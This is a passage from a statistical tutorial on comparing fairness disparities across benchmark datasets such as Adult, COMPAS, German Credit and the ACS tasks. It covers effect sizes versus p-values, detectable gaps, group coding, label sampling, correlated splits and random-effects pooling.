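Researchers often run the same test on several datasets, such as Adult and COMPAS, and want to know which has the largest disparity. P-values cannot rank the datasets by disparity, because they also depend on the number of people in each one. For example, if the invented table kept its approval rates of 0.20 for men and 0.10 for women but had fewer people, the p-value would rise even though the disparity stayed the same.

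| Men | Women | Gap | Phi | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 6.9 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 200 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

Phi is z divided by the square root of the number of people. It equals the correlation between sex and the decision, so it stays the same as the sample shrinks. Pearson's chi-squared, G, the empirical likelihood statistic and N times the projection distance all behave like z² here, so they shrink in proportion to the sample size.

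In the earlier results from Becker and colleagues, XGBoost had a larger score distance on German Credit than on Adult (0.083 against 0.057), but the evidence for it was weaker (a p-value of 0.04 against less than 0.01).

A significant gap in one dataset and a nonsignificant gap in another do not show that the gaps differ. For example, the largest and smallest samples in the table have the same gap. To compare two independent datasets, the auditor tests the difference between their gaps. The standard error of that difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two gaps. If the gaps are 0.10 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.013 and 0.010, the difference is 0.06, its standard error is 0.016, and z is 3.7.

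### The smallest difference a dataset can reveal

Before reading anything into a nonsignificant result, an auditor should work out how large a gap the test could have found. The two-proportion test at the 0.05 level rejects when the estimated gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is g, the estimate is approximately normal around g, so

power ≈ Φ(g/SE − 1.96)

Since Φ(0.84) is 0.80, the test has 80% power when

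g = (1.96 + 0.84) · SE = 2.8 · SE

For the full table, the standard error is 0.0144, so the smallest detectable gap is 0.04. With one tenth of the rows, the smallest detectable gap is 0.13, which is larger than the actual gap of 0.10.

*KAISEN* applies the same formula to true positive rates, using the number of positive labels in the smallest subgroup, and divides the observed equalized-odds gap by the result. This ratio predicted which gaps were significant far better than the raw gap did. That is to be expected, because the ratio is roughly z divided by 2.8. For the same reason, it is no better than z for ranking disparities. (The paper's table gives a detectable gap of 0.016 with 8,000 people per group, but only 73% power for a gap of 0.05. These figures are incompatible, probably because one counts everyone in the group and the other only people with positive labels.)

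The next table applies the formula to five common benchmark datasets. Their sizes and group ratios come from *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of methods for training fairer models. The table assumes that the auditor holds out 30% of the records and that the classifier's approval rate equals the share of positive labels.

| Dataset and groups | People held out | Smaller group | Smallest detectable gap |
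|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income (California), sex | 58,700 | 27,600 | 0.011 |
| Adult, sex | 13,600 | 4,400 | 0.022 |
| Bank marketing, age | 12,400 | 320 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS, sex | 1,850 | 350 | 0.08 |
| German Credit, age | 300 | 57 | 0.19 |

Bank marketing is nearly as large as Adult, but its smallest detectable gap is more than twice as big because only one person in 39 belongs to the smaller age group.

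Criteria that use the label leave even fewer people to compare. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), an audit of several datasets, reports error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative labels. In its hospital data on diabetes, the comparison of true positive rates by race uses groups with only 43 and 31 positives. If the true positive rate is near 0.5, the smallest detectable gap is 0.33. Each positive is a hospital stay, and the stays come from only 38 and 24 patients, so they are not fully independent and the smallest detectable gap is actually larger.

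### How the benchmarks differ

Even with equal sample sizes, the same gap would not mean the same thing in every dataset. Most of the figures below come from the survey by Le Quy and colleagues, and those for ACS Income are from Han and colleagues.

| Dataset | Place and period | Records | Positive labels | Meaning of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US, 1994 | 45,222 | 25% | Income above $50,000 |
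| COMPAS | Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | 6,172 | 45% | New arrest within two years |
| German Credit | Germany, 1973–1975 | 1,000 | 70% | Paid every installment on time |
| Bank marketing | Portugal, 2008–2013 | 45,211 | 12% | Opened a term deposit |
| ACS Income | California, 2018 | 195,665 | 41% | Income above $50,000 |

A positive gap favors a group in Adult, where the positive label means an income above $50,000, but harms it in COMPAS, where the label means reoffending. In Bank Marketing, the positive label means that a person subscribed to a term deposit, which is neither a benefit nor a penalty.

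Papers that use the same dataset may also use different samples of it. Becker and colleagues used 7,214 COMPAS records, and the usual filters leave 6,172. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses 5,855, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) keeps only the 5,278 Black and white defendants, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses 5,050. *Where to Intervene?* also moves the ACS Income cutoff from $50,000 to the median, about $38,000, so its gaps on that dataset are not comparable with those measured at $50,000.

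Data preparation also matters. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported for Adult in five earlier papers differed by as much as 17 percentage points. Their summary lists sex and race as the protected attributes for the bank marketing dataset, which has neither according to Le Quy and colleagues. The results in Han and colleagues' paper correctly use age, however.

### Group coding

How a researcher groups people can change a gap more than the classifier does. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a method that sets a separate threshold for each group. Narla measured disparity as the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, with no minimum group size. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one always has a rate of 0 or 1, and one model's equalized-odds gap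 was 1.000, the largest possible value. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.296.

These small groups also changed the main finding. Among 14 combinations of model and dataset with a statistical parity gap above 0.2, the method reduced the gap in nine. After Narla removed the small groups, the method reduced it in 13.

Some records fit none of the usual groups. The mortgage data in *Same Model, Different People* has a "joint" category for applications whose two applicants differ in sex or race. A lender's gap between men and women depends on whether the auditor counts these applications and which group the auditor puts them in.

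The problem is worse in German Credit, where nobody can recover the applicants' sex from the popular version of the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 226 datasets, explains that one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. The original documentation assigned each code to one sex, and researchers still use that documentation. The German Credit results for women and men discussed earlier therefore compare groups that do not correspond to the sexes.

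### Labels and sampling

German Credit covers only people who received a loan, and its creators included extra bad credits to balance the classes. Sampling by label changes some criteria but not others. Suppose a sample from the invented table with labels includes everyone with a positive label but only a quarter of those with negative labels. The true and false positive rates stay the same, but the men's approval rate rises from 0.20 to 0.39 and the women's from 0.10 to 0.22, so the statistical parity gap grows from 0.10 to 0.17. Gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds can therefore carry over from such a sample to the full population, provided that selection depended only on the label. For statistical parity, the auditor must first reweight the records to the true shares of each label.

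The COMPAS data has a similar distortion, caused by a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica applied a two-year cutoff to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had, so the data overstates the rate of reoffending. If the extra reoffenders resemble the others, the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. However, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend is too high, which affects comparisons of predictive parity such as the 3.8-point gap discussed earlier.

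### From Adult to the ACS tasks

Dissatisfaction with the Adult dataset led researchers to create replacements. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found 118 articles that used Adult, more than any other dataset, and objected that predicting income from census answers has little social use. About 7% of the records have missing values, people tend to underreport their income, and the file caps capital gains at $99,999.

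The income cutoff causes the most trouble for fairness research. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reconstructed a larger version of the data from census sources. The $50,000 cutoff was at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier that predicts no woman earns more than $50,000 is therefore right about 89% of women. Fairness gaps also change with the cutoff, so a result at $50,000 may not hold at $30,000.

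*Retiring Adult* introduced five prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey: income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. The tasks cover all US states and several years, and researchers can choose their own income cutoff. Han and colleagues used the California versions, which range from 80,329 records (moving house) to 378,817 (employment).

These five tasks solve the problems of age and size, but they draw on overlapping groups of respondents, so they are not independent datasets. The new income task is still a stand-in for a decision such as a loan.

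### Gaps, ratios and base rates

Han and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, without any fairness method, on ten random splits of each dataset. Here are some of the results, with standard deviations across splits:

| Dataset and groups | Gap in positive decisions (points) | Lower rate as a share of the higher | Recommended for fairness research |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 62% | Yes |
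| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 33% | Yes |
| German Credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 84% | No |
| Bank marketing, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 44% | No |
| ACS Income, sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 79% | Yes |
| ACS moving house, sex | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 100% | No |

Adult and COMPAS have almost the same gap, but the ratio is much more extreme in Adult because positive decisions are rarer there. Both measures are valid. The gap is the number of extra positive decisions one group receives per 100 people, while the ratio divides one group's rate of positive decisions by the other's. Researchers should choose between them before seeing the results, because the two measures can rank datasets differently.

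Han and colleagues advise against datasets where the bias is small or varies a lot between splits. German Credit's bias varies too much, although its average gap is larger than that of ACS Income, which they recommend. This is a sensible way to choose data for testing new methods, but it favors large datasets and does not rank datasets by the size of their disparities.

Small datasets also tend to have larger average gaps if researchers ignore the sign of each gap. When the true gap is zero, the absolute value of the estimate averages about 0.8 standard errors. Across independent German Credit test sets of 300 people, a classifier with no true gap between the age groups would have an average absolute gap of about 5.4 points. For ACS Income, the average would be 0.3 points.

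A classifier's gap in positive decisions can also be compared with the gap in the labels themselves. *The Pokémon Theorem* reports that the rate of positive labels differs by 19.9 points between men and women in Adult, and by 8.6 points between white and non-white people in ACS Income. A classifier that was always right would have these same gaps in its positive decisions. The classifiers of Han and colleagues had a gap of 16.7 points by sex on Adult and 9.8 points by race on ACS Income. The gap was larger on Adult, but it exceeded the gap in the labels only on ACS Income. Whether the ACS Income result is worse depends on how far the auditor trusts the labels.

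Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how base rates limit other criteria. They assume that the score is calibrated overall, so that people with a score of 0.3 have positive labels 30% of the time. Then

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE · [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)]

Imbalance is a weighted difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same label. Miscalibration is a weighted difference between the groups' rates of positive labels among people with the same score. MSE is the average squared difference between the score and the label.

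In the invented table, 80% of people with positive labels and 64% of people with negative labels are men, a difference of 0.16. With an MSE of 0.10, the two terms must add up to 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016. If the women's rate of positive labels were 0.19 instead of 0.10, the difference would fall to 0.014 and the total to 0.0014. An equally accurate model would then have less than a tenth of the combined unfairness, only because the groups' rates of positive labels are closer. On COMPAS, Elzayn and Goldin varied the number of features and found that the measured total closely followed the formula.

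The two terms can have opposite signs and cancel, so a small total does not rule out large violations. But given the identity, it is hard to attribute a small gap to the training method when the groups in a dataset have nearly equal base rates.

### Which statistics carry over

Some statistics have the same units in every dataset, while others depend on how the researcher encoded the features or scaled the model.

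| Statistic | What changes it besides the disparity | Use across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in rates | Group coding, base rates | Yes, with an interval |
| Ratio of rates | Which outcome counts as positive, overall rate | Yes, for the same kind of outcome |
| Standardized score distance | Share of the population measured | Yes, if that share is similar |
| Unstandardized score distance | Scale of the scores | Only for calibrated probabilities |
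| Phi, mutual information | Relative group sizes | Only with similar group shares |
| AUC of a second model that predicts the group | Type of model and size of its training sample | Only if both are the same |
| Projection distance | Feature units, density near the boundary | No |
| Gradient loss ratio, fAux score | Score scale, length of the flow, number of columns | No |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Kernel, its width, feature units | No |
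| z, chi-squared, p-value | Sample size | No |

Phi does not grow with sample size, but like mutual information, it falls when one group is a small share of the sample. If women made up 1% of the invented sample, phi would be 0.025 instead of 0.13.

Projection distances depend on the units of the features. If an auditor multiplies every feature by ten and adjusts the classifier to match, each person's score stays the same, but the squared distance becomes 100 times larger. Dividing by the scale of the null distribution removes the dependence on units but makes the result depend on sample size again.

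The chance level of the normalized fAux score depends on the number of columns. After Han and colleagues turned each category into its own column, Adult had 101 columns and ACS Income had 908, so the chance level is about 0.10 for Adult and about 0.03 for ACS Income.

### Why repeated splits are not independent evidence

A common way to strengthen a result is to split one dataset many times and report how often the test rejects. The splits reuse the same people. Suppose that the dataset has N records and each test set contains m of them, chosen at random. For a fixed classifier, the estimated gaps from two test sets have a correlation of about m/N, so K splits contain as much information as

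K / [1 + (K − 1) · m/N]

independent test sets. With 1,000 splits and 30% of the records in each test set, this is 3.3. More splits hardly help, because 3.3 test sets of that size contain as many records as the whole dataset. Retraining the classifier for each split adds variation, but the training sets overlap as well.

A fair classifier can have a high rejection rate across random splits if the full sample has a gap between groups by chance. In about 5% of datasets, that gap will be at least two standard errors. If it is exactly two standard errors, test sets with 30% of the records will have an average z of about 1.1, and roughly 15% of the splits will reject at the 0.05 level. So the rates of 11.6% and 16.6% that Si and colleagues found for fairness-trained classifiers on Arrhythmia and COMPAS are weaker evidence of unfairness than 1,000 splits might suggest.

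*The Pokémon Theorem* states that when its ten random seeds split the same rows, its intervals apply only to that dataset. For one experiment on COMPAS, where every seed uses all the rows, it resamples the whole dataset 200 times instead. This better shows how the result would vary with a new sample of defendants.

### A procedure for comparing datasets

A fair comparison needs most of its decisions in advance.

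1. Choose one criterion, one effect size and one rule for setting the threshold. Decide which outcome is favorable in each dataset, and give every gap a sign that shows which group it favors.
2. Define the groups in the same way wherever possible, and set a minimum size. *Same Model, Different People* requires 100 test records for decision rates, in addition to its minimum of 30 positive and 30 negative labels for error rates.
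3. Estimate each gap on people whom the classifier has not seen, and compute every interval by the same method. If people appear more than once, resample people rather than records.
4. Match the number of people in each group before comparing rejection rates, or any statistic that chance pushes upward in small samples. For equal opportunity, match the number of people with positive labels.

The choice of interval matters most in small groups. For gaps, *Retiring Adult* uses Newcombe's method, which combines the intervals for each group's rate and works well when a rate is close to 0 or 1. For the sample of 20 men and 10 women, this method gives an interval of −0.23 to 0.33, while the simpler formula gives −0.16 to 0.36.

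Intervals also show when a ranking makes finer distinctions than the data support. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* estimates models with different fairness targets on two datasets. For law school data, the intervals were narrow enough to separate models with neighboring targets. For COMPAS, models with targets of 0.2 and 0.5 had overlapping intervals even though their point estimates were far apart. Two kinds of bootstrap also gave different results for the same model, so using a different kind for each dataset could create a difference between the datasets' results.

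When a gap is close to a cutoff, the verdict can depend on numerical settings unrelated to the people in the data. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models with different numerical settings and checked whether their gaps stayed on the same side of 0.05. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained 0.05 changed, and none of the other 43 did.

### Combining the results

A simple average treats a dataset of 300 people like one of 50,000. Weighting by precision alone has the opposite fault, since the largest dataset then dominates even if it is unusual. A random-effects summary assumes that each dataset has its own true gap and that these gaps vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ. The weight of dataset k is

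1 / (SE_k² + τ²)

Take four invented datasets with independent samples.

| Dataset | Gap | SE | Weight by precision alone | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 31% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 53% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.040 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.020 | 13% | 25% |

To estimate τ, the researcher first computes the precision-weighted mean, here 0.067. The statistic Q adds up the squared distance of each gap from this mean, divided by its squared standard error. If all four datasets had the same true gap, Q would average 3, one less than the number of datasets. It is 19.2, so the true gaps almost certainly differ. With wₖ = 1/SE_k² and K datasets, a standard estimate is

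τ² = [Q − (K − 1)] / [Σwₖ − Σwₖ²/Σwₖ]

or zero if this is negative. Here τ is 0.037, and the random-effects mean is 0.083. With an adjustment for the small number of datasets, its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.16. The corresponding range for the true gap in a new dataset is −0.10 to 0.27, so these four results say very little about a fifth.

The standard errors must reflect the variation that comes from sampling people, so standard deviations across splits or random seeds, such as those of Han and colleagues, cannot be used in their place.

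Results often vary widely between datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models on 44 datasets, using a baseline and seven methods intended to reduce unfairness. The gaps in statistical parity and equalized odds ranged from 0 to 1, and no method was consistently best. Each of the study's 136 scenarios combines a dataset with protected attributes. Several scenarios can use the same records, so a summary should not count them as 136 independent pieces of evidence.

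*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions on a new one without further training. Its 120 main tasks combine five ACS prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states. All the tasks use the 2018 survey, and the 15 for each state draw on the same pool of respondents. The paper reports that its method improved average fairness measures by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest model of this kind, while accuracy fell by 2% to 11%. The reported standard deviations over three random seeds do not measure how much the gaps between groups would change with new respondents. A random-effects summary would have to allow for the shared respondents, for example by resampling people within each state and recomputing all 15 gaps together. The 12 extra tasks from six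 other benchmarks are a better check of whether the method works outside one survey.

Narla discloses that its eight evaluations include one law school dataset twice. The two runs differ mainly in whether the classifier receives race as an input. For one type of model, the method reduced the gap from 0.351 to 0.030 in one run and from 0.342 to 0.014 in the other. Narla also reports that the method increased the gap in three of four cases with an initial gap below 0.05. Four cases are few, and an absolute gap of 0.005 can fall by at most 0.005, so even random changes would usually increase it.

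### The population behind the sample

Every conclusion in these comparisons depends on the audit sample being representative of the population concerned. A confidence interval accounts for random variation in sampling from that population, but not for sampling from the wrong one. The survey behind Adult was designed to represent the US population in 1994, though Adult's creators then filtered the records. COMPAS covers defendants in one Florida county, and German Credit leaves out everyone the bank refused. *Retiring Adult* found that gaps differ between US states, so results from even an excellent California sample may not hold in Texas.

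The labels also have to represent the right outcome. COMPAS records new arrests, not new offenses, and policing differs between neighborhoods. Suppose that police arrest 80% of reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. In both groups, a classifier flags 70% of the reoffenders who are arrested and 30% of those who are not. The true positive rate measured from arrests would be 0.70 in both groups, but the classifier would flag 62% of all reoffenders in the first group and 46% in the second. A larger sample with the same labels would estimate the measured gap of zero more precisely but would not correct the error.
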